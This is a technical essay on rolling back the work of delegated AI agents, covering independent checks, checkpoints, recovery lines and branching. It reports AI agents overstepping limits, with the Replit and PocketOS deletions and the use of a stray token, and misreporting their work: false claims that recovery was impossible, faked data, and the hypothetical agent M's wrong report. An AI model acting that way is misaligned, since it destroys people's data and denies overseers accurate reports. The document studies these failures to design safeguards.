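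Even POLAR's airline gains may not come from its search for reversals, because a version with almost no usable reversals, which refused nearly every change, gained about as much as the full one. The scores also measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so POLAR's safety benefit is still untested.

The four systems differ most in how they treat an action that has no reversal.

| System | What it prepares | What happens after a failure | Action with no reversal |
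|---|---|---|---|
| Planarian | Snapshots and old database values | It runs compensations, then restores the sandbox | Refuses it |
| Atomix | A class and, where possible, a compensation for each tool | It compensates for completed effects and discards waiting ones | Holds it until commit |
| Cordon | A shadow copy and an outbox | It discards both | Holds it until the checks pass |
| POLAR | A possible sequence of reversals | It does not carry out the reversal | Blocks it |

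Holding N's emails is better than refusing them, because the job requires them. Refusing makes sense for actions the job doesn't need, such as M deleting a customer.

### Keeping the classification away from the agent

All four systems determine how to treat an action before it takes effect, without relying on the acting agent to say whether it is reversible. In Atomix, adapters classify the tool calls that the agent chooses. When N calls the email tool, the runtime holds the message even if N's context contains an attacker's instruction to send it immediately.

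M has already misreported its own work, and N might call an email reversible because it could send a correction. Neither mistake would affect a label that a developer attached to the tool last month, and an auditor can inspect that label without reconstructing what the agent knew at the time.

The label still has to match what the tool can do. S's permission to change columns covers both adding an empty column and deleting a full one, so a single label for the tool would be wrong for one of them. Either the label has to depend on the call's arguments, or the company has to split the tool in two. Tools that run any command an agent writes are even harder to label. When a call's effects can't be described, Cordon either rejects the call or records it as unprotected.

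The class of some actions also depends on circumstances that change during the job. For example, a rule could make a plan change restorable only until the billing system issues the next bill. POLAR supports such conditions and checks them against the data in the environment instead of the model's account of it, so the agent doesn't decide whether the change is still restorable.

Classifying tools in advance moves the risk of error from the agent to whoever writes the labels. One wrong label let 300 of the 500 invalid emails through Atomix, and the same error would recur on every job that used the tool. But people can check for such errors before a job starts by calling each tool in a test account, running its registered reversal and comparing the result with the original state.

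## Deciding to roll back without relying on the agent's diagnosis

A tested reversal still has to be started. The company has saved every old value it needs to move the 150 customers back, but nobody has a reason to use those values, because M reported that no customer has moved.

### Four decisions in one rollback

Deciding to roll back involves four separate decisions, and M could get any of them wrong.

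| Decision | Correct answer in the billing change | What happens if M decides wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Is something wrong? | Yes: 150 customers are on the new plan and 250 are on the old one | M reports that nothing has changed, so nobody acts |
| Which state should the company return to? | The customer table at 13:58, before M started (checkpoint C-9) | M picks a state from 14:10, when some customers had already moved |
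| Should the rollback go ahead? | Yes: the old plans still exist, and restoring them is cheap | M says the old plans are lost, so nobody tries |
| Did it work? | Only if all 400 customers have their old plans | M reports success after restoring 140 of the 150 |

A company can take one of these decisions away from M and still leave M in control. For example, an alarm that detects the half-finished table is little help if the engineer who receives it asks M whether the old plans still exist and accepts the answer.

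### What independence requires

A rollback is independent of the acting agent if nothing the agent produces, including reports, files and tool calls, can prevent the rollback, determine its target or certify its success. M can still avoid a rollback by doing the job properly, because a check of the database will then find all 400 customers on the new plan, but claiming to have done the job isn't enough.

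An engineer can test whether a design is independent by replacing M's report with the opposite report and keeping the database, the payments and the clock the same. If the design is independent, the decision whether to roll back, the state restored and the verdict on the rollback will not change.

Many designs still rely on the agent's diagnosis indirectly. If O decides whether to roll back but knows only what M told it, M's report still determines the outcome. M could also destroy the saved state through its tool calls. If M's credential covers checkpoint C-9 as well as the customer table, one mistaken deletion can remove both the table and the means of restoring it.

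M may still ask for a rollback, since ignoring an agent that has noticed its own mistake would be wasteful. Its request should trigger a check instead of an immediate restore, partly because an attacker can misuse agent-requested restores.

### Why the judgement fails along with the action

The case for independence doesn't assume that agents lie. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. M judges how its work went from its context.
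2. When M takes a wrong action, the cause is often an error in that context, such as a false assumption or a misread result.
3. Unless M later reads something that corrects the error, and acts on it, the error also distorts M's judgement of the outcome.
4. M's judgement therefore tends to be least reliable when its action was wrong, which is when the company needs a rollback.

High overall reporting accuracy can hide missed failures. Suppose M does 100 jobs, fails at ten and reports the outcome correctly for 95. If all five false reports come from failed jobs, M has missed half of its failures.

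The third premise is the most open to dispute, because agents constantly receive corrections through error messages and failed tests. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence on whether agents use them. In 68 of their 95 failed runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

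Noticing a problem didn't help much either. The agent responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

These figures probably make agents look worse than they are. The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out those in which an agent corrected its mistake and finished the task. Even within the sample, agents repaired some real errors before a different error made the run fail. The study shows that agents often fail to correct a mistake even when the evidence of it is in their context, but it doesn't measure what share of their mistakes they catch.

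### Replit: a false claim that recovery was impossible

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but according to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data.

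The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes his 19 July post that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". Fortune reports that he recovered the data "manually", which may only mean that he started the rollback himself. The correct answer was available without the agent, because Replit's own documentation, quoted in The Stack (2025), states that a rollback also reverses database changes.

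The agent admitted that something was wrong and called it a "catastrophic failure", but it gave a false answer on whether recovery was possible. That question affects both the choice of rollback target and the decision to go ahead. Lemkin had a working rollback function, and the agent's answer gave him a reason not to try it. He posted about the deletion on 18 July and about the recovery a day later. If his provider had kept old versions for only a few hours, he could have lost the data in that time.

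Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent. That is reasonable advice, but it relies on each user being suspicious at the right moment. A rollback control that attempts the restore and reports the result would work without that suspicion. Lemkin also could not have relied on the agent to confirm that the restored database was correct. According to The Register, he had already complained that the agent covered up bugs with invented data and lied about a unit test, an automatic check of one piece of code.

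### PocketOS: a confession that didn't help recovery

In April 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, deleted the company's production database. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a test environment when it had a problem with a credential. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, in nine seconds. The volume held both the live database and its backups.

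When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not verified this, and had run a destructive action without being asked. It also listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this "the agent on the record, in writing", and Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) said that the agent "did not hallucinate".

Parts of the confession match the known facts, since nobody had asked for a deletion and the volume held production data. But the text Crane quotes doesn't mention the token, which both he and Railway treat as central to the accident. It also describes deleting a database volume as the most "irreversible action possible", although the data was recovered in this case.

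Press reports differ on this last point, mainly because reporters gathered their facts at different times. Crane wrote his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when he had restored a three-month-old backup and Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover anything newer. So Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, described the data from the months in between as permanently lost, and Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data. But on 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full".

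*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, says the customer has all its data again. The later reports of the recovery are more credible because Crane, who had been very critical of Railway, confirmed it. The claim that no data is missing rests mainly on Railway's word.

Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps offsite disaster backups whether or not a customer sets up its own, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the interface. He doesn't say which copy Railway used. Whichever it was, the recovery depended on a copy that survived the agent's deletion and on Railway being able to find it. The confession plays no role in the recovery in any of these accounts.

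People also misjudged the recovery. Crane relied on what he could see and restored the database to its state three months earlier, so his customers had to rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database while the payment service continued to bill them. Keeping the agent out of the decision would not have prevented this. A company needs to know before the job starts which backups exist and who can restore them, and the safest way to find out is to restore one in a test account.

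Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, matching a delay its dashboard already had. The deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to stop, but many people could notice a missing database within two days.

### How well models locate a fault

A company could ask another model to read the whole audit trail and identify the agent and step at fault, then roll back to the state just before that step. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark for this kind of diagnosis, contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In each run, a person has marked the responsible agent and the decisive mistake, meaning the step whose correction would have avoided the failure.

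Wang and colleagues had Claude read 88 of these runs without the human labels and record the step where the error first entered. Claude chose the same step as the human labelers in 40 runs (45%) and was within one step of theirs in 52 (59%). Agreement within one step was 66% in the shorter runs but only 45% in the longer runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. Returning to the wrong step is also likely to waste the most work in long runs.

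The earliest error and the decisive mistake can be different steps, so these percentages don't measure accuracy. In 37 runs the model chose an earlier step than the person did, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the false assumption that a later step acted on. Both answers may be correct, but they lead to rollbacks to different checkpoints. In the billing change, one reader might blame M for stopping after 150 customers, and another might blame O for a vague prompt at 14:00.

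The human labels also miss some causes. In 26 of the 58 longer runs in the full benchmark, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and in 25 of those the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human labelers attributed 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator. Restoring that agent would not have fixed the crash or the made-up answer.

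Models did better at identifying faults in the coding experiments by Dai and colleagues, but even those results are a weak basis for choosing a restore point automatically, especially when the company can return to the state before the delegation without identifying the fault.

### Outside checks, deadlines and a default of abort

An invariant is a condition that should stay true throughout a job. In the billing change, for example, the 400 customers on O's list must remain 400 rows in the table. The trusted runtime can count the rows itself after every change and start a rollback immediately if M deletes or duplicates a customer.

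This count would not detect M's actual failure, because a table with 150 customers moved still has 400 rows. The company also needs a completion condition that all 400 customers have the new plan by the end of the job. A half-finished table is normal at 14:10, so the runtime has to wait to check this condition until M stops or the 16:00 limit in D-17 arrives, whichever comes first. Because of the time limit, the check still runs if an agent hangs or repeats the same step and never sends a report.

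With both conditions in place, the runtime can follow this procedure:

1. Before M starts, it saves C-9 where M's credential can't reach it and loads the checks that the company has written.
2. After each change, it tests the invariants. A violation ends M's work and starts the rollback.
3. When M stops, or at 16:00, it blocks further calls from M and counts the listed customers who have the new plan.
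4. If the count is 400, it commits the work. If the count is lower, or if the check can't run, it returns the customers to their plans in C-9.
5. It compares the restored rows with the saved copy and alerts a person to any difference.

In the example, the runtime counts 150 customers and restores them. M reports that nobody has moved, but the runtime would do the same whatever M reported. The runtime aborts by default, so when evidence is missing, the company loses some work but doesn't accept unchecked work. Aborting can't recall emails or refunds that N has already sent, so those still need staging or compensation.

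This procedure restores the state before the delegation regardless of why M stopped. It needs no diagnosis, but it leaves the cause, such as a faulty prompt from O, in place, so a retry can fail the same way. The runtime should therefore enforce the limit of two retries in D-17 and then wait for somebody to review the instructions. Tomašev and colleagues warn of similar loops, in which a task passes back and forth between agents that are barely qualified for it, and suggest waiting periods and rising fees for repeated delegation.

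They also list several triggers that don't depend on the sub-agent's account, including a cancelled task, a failed check on an intermediate result and an unresponsive sub-agent. But in their usual sequence, the delegating agent diagnoses the root cause before it chooses a response. In M's case, the delegating agent is O, whose main evidence is M's report. For urgent cases they want responses prepared in advance, which is closer to the procedure above.

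### What existing systems leave to a model

The system in *AgentRewind* leaves most of the decisions to the acting agent. The agent decides when it can make no further progress, chooses the checkpoint to return to and writes a summary of the failed attempt for the next one. An outside program checks whether the finished task meets the requirements.

The researchers tested the system on 82 long engineering tasks, in which the outside program responded to each submission by describing the first unmet requirement. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it continued from its current state after a failure, and 87.8% when it could rewind. The researchers also tried both methods on 50 stuck runs, starting from the same state. Rewinding rescued 30% of them, compared with 8% for continuing.

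A model can therefore make useful decisions about rollback, at least under these conditions. The outside program reported the agent's failures, so the agent didn't have to discover them itself. Its choices affected only files in a workspace, so a bad choice of checkpoint wasted effort without harming anyone. Effects on outside services were beyond the system's reach. M has no such program to correct its false belief that nobody has moved, so it has no reason to rewind.

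STRATUS, described by Kang and colleagues, decides whether to keep or reverse an agent's work without relying on the agent's own report. It divides repair work into limited transactions, each with a checkpoint. A separate undo agent keeps a stack of executed actions and can reverse them, starting with the most recent. Under a rule called Transactional Non-Regression, the system commits or aborts each transaction based on a single number for the severity of the problem. As its name suggests, the rule aims to avoid leaving things worse than before.

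The result of such a rule depends heavily on how severity is measured. If severity in the billing change means the number of customers who still need the new plan, M's unfinished work lowers it from 400 to 250, and the rule would keep the half-moved table. If it means the number of customers whose plan differs from the one in their latest email, the result depends on what N has sent. The undo agent can also make mistakes, although it has less to decide when it is given a stack of recorded actions than when it is asked to work out what went wrong.

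DART focuses on choosing where to roll back to. *AgentRewind* describes it as selecting restore points from which the task can sensibly resume, for agents whose work follows an explicit structure. The developer has to define that structure and the recovery boundaries, so DART suits a fixed billing procedure better than an open-ended instruction. If the developer sets those boundaries before the job, the agent has less influence over the rollback target, but something else still has to detect the failure and confirm the recovery.

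### Reversibility and human decisions

Automatic rollback is not appropriate for every failure. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the choice of response is "ultimately governed by the task's reversibility". A failure in a reversible sub-task may lead to automatic re-delegation, while one in an irreversible and highly critical task must lead to immediate termination or a decision by a person.

Under this rule, the runtime can restore M's plan changes by itself. If N starts sending wrong refunds, the runtime should stop N and call the billing manager, because charging customers again is another external effect and some of them may be entitled to the money. The rule is less clear about irreversible failures that hardly matter, such as a spelling mistake in one email, where stopping the whole job would be excessive.

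The company should also consider whether it can reverse the rollback. The runtime could save the table as it stands at 16:00 before restoring the old plans, so that an engineer can recover M's work if the check turns out to be wrong. This requires storing one more copy and makes automatic rollback much easier to justify. The copy also preserves evidence for whoever investigates M's failure.

A human who makes the decision can still be influenced by the agent's diagnosis, as Lemkin was by his agent's false claim even though he was in charge of his own project. The manager should first see the database's count, the payment provider's list and the result of a trial restore, and only then M's explanation, labelled as such. The company also has to decide what happens if she doesn't answer by the deadline. The runtime can then restore C-9 for the plan changes and keep N stopped for the refunds.

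### What the agent knows and the checks miss

M has read every error message and chosen every step, so ignoring its diagnosis appears to waste the best-informed source. Some of the evidence in *AgentRewind* supports this objection. Removing the agent's summaries of its failed attempts lowered the success rate from 87.8% to 51.2%, which is below the rate without any rewinding.

One of their tasks also shows the drawback of always returning to the start. An agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue a set of files, six of which were deliberately faulty and had to stay that way. A wrong setting in the cataloguing step overwrote those six. An agent that could only restart from the beginning recovered the files each time but lost its finished repairs, and never met all the requirements in 26 restarts. An agent that could choose among checkpoints returned to just before the cataloguing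 step, kept the repairs and completed the task.

Once the table is safe, M's account of the error can still help an engineer or a new agent do the job properly. The runtime can also look for a restore point later than C-9 without asking M. It tests saved states from newest to oldest and stops at the first that satisfies every invariant. This works if the company wants to resume the job, but to abandon the price change it still has to return to C-9, because a table with 150 customers already moved satisfies the row count.

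Invariants can also be wrong, because they depend on their author's judgement. If a customer closes her account at 15:00, the count falls to 399 and the runtime may reverse good work. If O has put the wrong region on the list, all 400 customers can pass the check even though they are the wrong customers. Wang and colleagues traced 13 of their 95 failures to errors introduced before the work began, most of which involved a managing agent giving its team a garbled or different task. A check that O derived from its own prompt would repeat O's mistake, so a person should write the checks from the manager's original instruction.

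Tomašev and colleagues want agents to delegate a task only if somebody can verify its outcome precisely, and to keep splitting any task that can't be verified this way. That makes checks easier to write but doesn't ensure that they test the right thing. Whoever writes a check still has to judge what to test, but colleagues can read the check and try it on old data before the job, whereas M can judge its own failure only after it has happened.

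A second model could look for problems that no invariant covers, but it may miss the same failures as M. If each model misses 20% of failures independently, only 4% get past both, but if the second misses everything the first does, 20% still get through. Independence is hard to justify when both models read the same false report.

Evidence on whether a reviewing model helps is mixed. *AgentRewind* tested having a second model review each action and reject those it considered unsafe. With GPT-5.4, agents completed markedly fewer tasks with this review than without it, and with a smaller model it made little difference. The tests didn't measure how much damage the reviews prevented. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the unused evidence would have helped in 74% of their failed runs. But this is the annotating model's opinion about what might have helped, since they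 didn't rerun the agents with a judge.

The company can reduce the overlap by choosing a second model from another developer and giving it the database's list of changes instead of M's report. It can also let the second model request a rollback but not cancel one that a failed check has started. The second model's blind spots may then leave some failures undetected, but they can't block the other checks.

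### The cost of false rollbacks

Every outside check will sometimes reverse good work. It is still worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes.

Suppose the company runs 100 jobs like M's, and ten go wrong. Keeping a wrong result costs $3,000 in credits and staff time. M reports five of the ten failures and raises no false alarms. The outside check detects nine of the ten but also fails five of the 90 good jobs. A person can review a failed check for $50, and for simplicity we assume she is always right.

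| What starts the rollback | Total cost if each rollback costs $200 | Total cost if each rollback costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| M reports a failure | $16,000 | $25,000 |
| The outside check fails | $5,800 | $31,000 |
| The check fails and a person confirms the problem | $5,500 | $21,700 |

When rollbacks are cheap, the outside check leads to 14 of them, which cost $2,800 in total, and misses one failure, which costs $3,000. Relying on M leads to only five rollbacks but leaves five wrong results in place. Human review saves another $300, but that may not justify leaving the table wrong until someone is available to review it.

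The ranking changes when a rollback costs $2,000, perhaps because it also wipes out an afternoon's work by the billing clerks. In general, rolling back is worthwhile if

*p* × *K* > *R*

where *p* is the probability that the work is wrong, *K* is the cost of keeping wrong work, and *R* is the cost of a rollback. After a failed check, *p* is 9/14, or about 64%. The expected cost of keeping the work is then about $1,930. This is far more than $200 but slightly less than $2,000, so an automatic rollback no longer pays and human review becomes valuable.

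The result also depends on how many failures M reports. If M correctly reported nine of the ten, relying on it would cost $4,800 with cheap rollbacks, which is less than either alternative. But a company can't learn from M's reports how many failures they leave out. It has to check the finished work independently for a while, even if it later decides to trust M.

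## How far a rollback must reach among sub-agents

By the time a check shows that M's work is wrong, other agents may have used it. Suppose M enters a new monthly price of $39 instead of $29 for 150 customers in the customer table, and N looks up prices there to quote in its emails. N emails 60 of those customers before the runtime reverses M's changes. The reversal corrects the table, but those 60 people still expect to pay $39. N also still has the wrong prices in its context and may repeat them in later emails.

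Agents often have most of a run in which to build on an error. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the median error entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between an error and its symptom was 67% of the run. The gap is long partly by definition, because the researchers dated the symptom to the failing final output or the end of the run.

### Consistent states and recovery lines

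Computer scientists have long studied this problem in distributed systems, where separate programs cooperate by exchanging messages. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) defines a system's state as consistent if, for every message that one program's state shows as received, the sender's state shows it as sent. This definition goes back to Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* (1985).

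If M reports the average price to O at 14:20 and the company then restores M to its starting context, O has a report that the restored M never sent. Engineers commonly call such a report an orphan message, though Elnozahy and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a message that the sender may be unable to regenerate during recovery. To get rid of it, O has to return to a state from before 14:20. The reverse case, where M has sent a report that O hasn't received, is consistent because the report may still be on its way. The harness may have to deliver it again after a restore.

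Agents can also pass information without sending a message. When M writes a price and N reads it, N is affected as if M had sent the price directly. If N read the price at 14:15, the rollback has to return N to a state from before then.

A recovery line is the most recent consistent set of checkpoints, one for each agent, possibly taken at different times. In this example, the line might consist of M's starting context, N at 14:14 and O at 14:18. S needs no checkpoint because the restored M hasn't started it yet, so the harness can discard that instance. The wrong prices must also be removed from the customer table, or the restored N will read $39 again.

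### The domino effect

Agents that save checkpoints independently may have no useful recovery line. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, describe how a 1975 paper introduced the name "domino effect" for this danger, in which a single error can cost several interacting programs all their ability to recover. It can happen with only two agents. In this variation, O gives M the customers in batches:

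| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | O and M save their starting states |
| 14:05 | M reports on batch 1 |
| 14:10 | O saves a checkpoint |
| 14:15 | O sends M batch 2 |
| 14:20 | M saves a checkpoint |
| 14:25 | M reports on batch 2 |
| 14:30 | M fails |

M returns to 14:20, which makes its 14:25 report an orphan, so O returns to 14:10. At 14:10 O hadn't yet sent batch 2, but M's 14:20 checkpoint already contains it, so M has to return to 14:00. That makes M's 14:05 report an orphan too, so O also returns to 14:00, and neither agent can use the checkpoint it saved after that time.

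Coordinated checkpoints prevent this. In Chandy and Lamport's method, one program saves its state and sends the others a marker. Each of the others saves its own state when it first receives a marker, then passes the marker on before sending anything else. If messages arrive reliably and in order, any message recorded as received in one program's checkpoint is also recorded as sent in the sender's. According to Elnozahy and colleagues, the drawback is a long delay before the system can release output, because it must first checkpoint all the programs. For the billing change, it would make sense to take one checkpoint before a large batch of emails instead of one before each email.

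Logging is another way to prevent the domino effect. Johnson and Zwaenepoel prove in *Recovery in Distributed Systems Using Optimistic Message Logging and Checkpointing* that the effect can't occur if the system eventually logs all messages. A restored program can then process the logged messages again and arrive at its earlier state, provided it behaves the same way each time. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that language models may not, even at the setting meant to make their output repeatable. The harness could instead feed the agent its recorded replies and tool results without calling the model or the tools again. That could bring N from an old checkpoint up to 14:14, just before it read the prices. It wouldn't help M, because replaying M's replies would reproduce the $39.

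The survey also assumes that a failed program stops rather than continuing to run and produce wrong output. M kept running after its mistake, so the most recent consistent checkpoints may already contain the wrong price. The company therefore can't start its search from the moment somebody noticed the failure.

### Tracing what depends on M

Elnozahy and colleagues describe a graph for calculating a recovery line, with a node for each checkpoint. Arrows run from the sender of each message to its receiver, and from each stretch of a program's work to the next. The system marks the failed programs' current states and everything reachable from them. The recovery line consists of each program's last unmarked checkpoint.

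The company can apply the same idea to its audit trail, with data and external effects added:

1. Mark every action under the suspect delegation and any delegations below it.
2. Mark every read of a value that a marked action wrote, and every receipt of a prompt, message or result that a marked action sent.
3. Mark everything the receiving agent did afterwards, because the information stays in its context.
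4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they find nothing new.
5. For each marked agent, find the last checkpoint before its first marked action. If restoring it would also remove unmarked actions from the agent's context, mark those too and return to step 2.
6. Restore the marked data and agents, and list the marked external effects for compensation or review.

The trail for the wrong prices might contain these events:

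| Event | Time | What happened | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:06 | S adds the column | M's prompt to S |
| 2 | 14:10 | M moves 150 customers and enters $39 | D-17 and event 1 |
| 3 | 14:12 | N refunds 40 customers | O's prompt to N |
| 4 | 14:15 | N reads 60 of the new prices | Event 2 |
| 5 | 14:16 | N emails those 60 customers | Event 4 |
| 6 | 14:18 | N refunds 30 more customers | O's prompt to N, and N's context after event 4 |
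| 7 | 14:20 | M reports the average price to O | Event 2 |
| 8 | 14:22 | O sends the manager a revenue forecast | Event 7 |
| 9 | 14:25 | A clerk corrects a customer's address | Nothing in this job |

Step 1 marks events 1, 2 and 7, which belong to M's delegation or to S's below it. Step 2 marks N's read in event 4 and O's receipt of the report. Step 3 adds events 5, 6 and 8. Step 5 adds nothing if N restarts from its 14:14 checkpoint and O from its 14:18 one. The trace therefore marks seven of the nine events, leaving out the first 40 refunds and the clerk's correction.

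A marked event is suspect but not necessarily wrong. The 30 later refunds are in the set only because N had already read the wrong prices when it made them. If the payment provider's list shows $20 for each of 30 approved customers, the company can leave those refunds alone. It can also keep S's column if it is correct. But the 60 emails and the forecast contain the error, so the customers and the manager need corrections.

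Reversal is harder when other people have changed the same rows. The runtime should restore an old price only where the row still contains M's $39. If a clerk has changed the price since, a person has to decide what to do, because the new price may be a correction or a discount calculated from the wrong figure.

### Rollbacks that reach too little or too much

The trace depends on a complete record of reads. Suppose N looked up the prices through a direct connection that bypassed the gateway, so event 4 is missing from the record. The trace then marks events 1, 2, 7 and 8 but misses the emails, which seem to depend only on O's prompt. The company corrects the table and tells the manager, but 60 customers are left with the wrong price and N keeps working with $39 in its context.

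Reads are easy to miss because a database's list of changes normally contains only writes, so the gateway may have the only record of a read. It should log the query as well as the rows returned. If N asks for customers who are not yet on the new plan, the answer also depends on the 150 rows that the query left out because M had changed them. Where the record of reads has a gap, the company can assume that N read everything it had access to, which is safer but may mark all of N's work as affected.

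Reverting everything since 14:06 requires no record of reads. But it would erase the clerk's correction and charge 70 customers a total of $1,400 to reverse refunds that were probably right. A restore by time makes more sense at night, when nobody else is using the table, or when the records are too poor for a trace.

Both kinds of mistake have occurred in coding tools. *In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent*, a user's bug report about an October 2025 version of Cursor, describes undoing one agent's changes while several agents were open. This also undid the changes of all the other active agents up to that point. Someone replied on Cursor's forum that it looked like "a critical regression" in the new multi-agent feature and suggested a newer version.

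*Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents* describes the opposite fault in a March 2026 test version of Cursor. Returning to a checkpoint reversed the main agent's changes but not those of its sub-agents, which the user had to remove with Git. The reply confirmed that the fault was a known issue.

Anthropic's *file checkpointing* guide says that Claude Code's rewind function doesn't track sub-agents' edits, except those made by certain skills that run in the foreground. It also generally misses changes made by shell commands. The restore function in Amazon's coding agent Kiro similarly misses shell command changes, and it can also undo too much, because it overwrites any edits a person has since made to the same file. A developer who relies on either tool to undo delegated work needs a separate way to find what it missed.

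### Delegation as a nested transaction

Database theory offers a way to set a rollback's reach in advance. In his 1981 doctoral thesis, J. Eliot B. Moss developed nested transactions, in which a transaction can start child transactions. When a child commits, its changes pass to its parent and become permanent only when the outermost transaction commits. If the parent aborts, the system reverses all its children's work, even if they had committed. If a child aborts, the parent can continue and try something else.

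This fits delegation well. S would commit its column to M, M would commit the column and the plan changes to O, and nothing would become permanent until O committed the whole job. If S failed, M could start another sub-agent without losing its own work. If O aborted, the database would reverse the work of both M and S without anyone having to trace it.

The model is less helpful when somebody finds the error late. N can't see M's prices until M commits them to O, but if O accepts the $39, N can read it. The database can then no longer abort M's transaction alone. It has to abort O's, which also reverses any correct changes N has made to the table. Aborting O's transaction always reaches far enough within the database, but it may undo the entire job.

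External effects are a more serious problem, because aborting O's transaction can't recall N's emails unless they are still waiting in an outbox. Long tasks are also a problem, because databases commonly lock the rows that an unfinished transaction has changed. Clerks might be unable to edit 150 customer records while O waits two hours for an approval. Sagas avoid such long locks, but they let other agents see and use intermediate results.

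### Separate workspaces

Another option is to give each sub-agent its own copy of the data. For *Fork, Explore, Commit*, Wang and Zheng (2026) built BranchFS, a file system in which each branch starts with its parent's files and copies a file only when an agent changes it. A branch can have branches of its own, and each commits only to its immediate parent, much like a nested transaction. Aborting a branch discards its changes without affecting other branches.

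These operations are fast. Wang and Zheng measured the following medians over ten trials on a computer with 8 GB of memory:

| Operation | Smallest case | Largest case |
|---|---|---|
| Create a branch | 0.29 milliseconds with 100 files | 0.31 milliseconds with 10,000 files |
| Commit changes | 0.32 milliseconds for 1 KB | 2.1 milliseconds for 1 MB |
| Abort changes | 0.32 milliseconds for 1 KB | 0.89 milliseconds for 1 MB |

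Reading files is slower with BranchFS, at 1,655 megabytes a second in its ordinary mode compared with 8,800 without BranchFS. A faster mode for unmodified files reached 7,236. The difference would add little to the total running time of an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model.

However, BranchFS suits competing attempts better than divided work. When the first branch commits, the file system invalidates its siblings. S could work in a branch inside M's, but if M and N had sibling branches, M's commit would invalidate N's work. BranchFS can't yet merge siblings, and it doesn't undo external effects such as sent emails.

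Git can merge branches. The orchestrator in *SwarmResearch* (2026) gives every sub-agent its own Git branch and working folder, and can start a new agent from a combination of earlier branches. *GitLake* (2026) applies branches and merges to data tables instead of files. It reports that the data company Bauplan has run millions of jobs across hundreds of thousands of data branches, and describes the merge as a natural point for a person to review an agent's changes. These figures come from the system's developers. They show that data branches are practical at scale, at least for analytical data, but not how often a review catches an error like M's.

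Branches can also preserve an agent's own state. Li, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGit*, added commits, reverts and branches to LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. Each checkpoint includes the session history and the record of tool calls, so several attempts can continue from the same point without repeating earlier steps. If a job has *n* steps and step *i* has *x*ᵢ options, trying every combination from the start takes

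*n* × *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ

steps, while branching takes

*x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + … + *x*₁*x*₂…*x*ₙ

For a four-step job with one option at the first step and two at each of the others, running every combination takes 32 steps without branching and 15 with it.

In a test that compared prompts for analysing research abstracts, AgentGit finished faster than LangGraph alone and two other frameworks. It used about as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as LangGraph alone, which can also return to earlier states. The test didn't include recovery from an agent's error, so it gives little evidence about how well AgentGit would contain such an error.

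### Checking before a merge

For the billing change, the runtime could save O's state and the customer table before starting M on a branch of the table. S would work on a branch of M's branch. When M finishes, the runtime checks on M's branch that all 400 customers have the new plan and that every price matches the manager's instruction. It merges the branch and starts N only if both checks pass. The $39 price fails the second check, so the runtime discards the branch before N has read anything. O may still have received M's report, so it has to return to its saved state or at least learn that the report was wrong.

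M and N therefore no longer work in parallel. If M needs 20 minutes and N needs 15, the job takes 35 minutes instead of 20. N could save some time by drafting emails on its own branch while M works and holding them in the outbox. But a merge tool that checks only for conflicting edits to the same row or file would accept a draft that quotes $39 alongside a table that lists $29. The runtime therefore has to check the combined result, including the prices in the emails, before it releases anything. A merge after a restore needs further safeguards, which *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) bases on an execution record that the agents can't modify.

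## Repeated actions and revived permissions after a restore

The company returns N to its 14:14 checkpoint to correct the $39 price. N had refunded 30 customers at 14:18, and the company leaves those refunds in place because they were correct. But N's restored context predates the refunds and shows the 30 approved customers still waiting for their money, so N refunds them again and the company loses $600.

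The restore worked as designed but still caused new harm. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) calls this a duplicated effect, where one logical operation takes effect twice. The company can recover the money by charging the 30 customers $20 each, but the extra payments would still count as duplicates under the definition in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026).

### Why the payment provider pays twice

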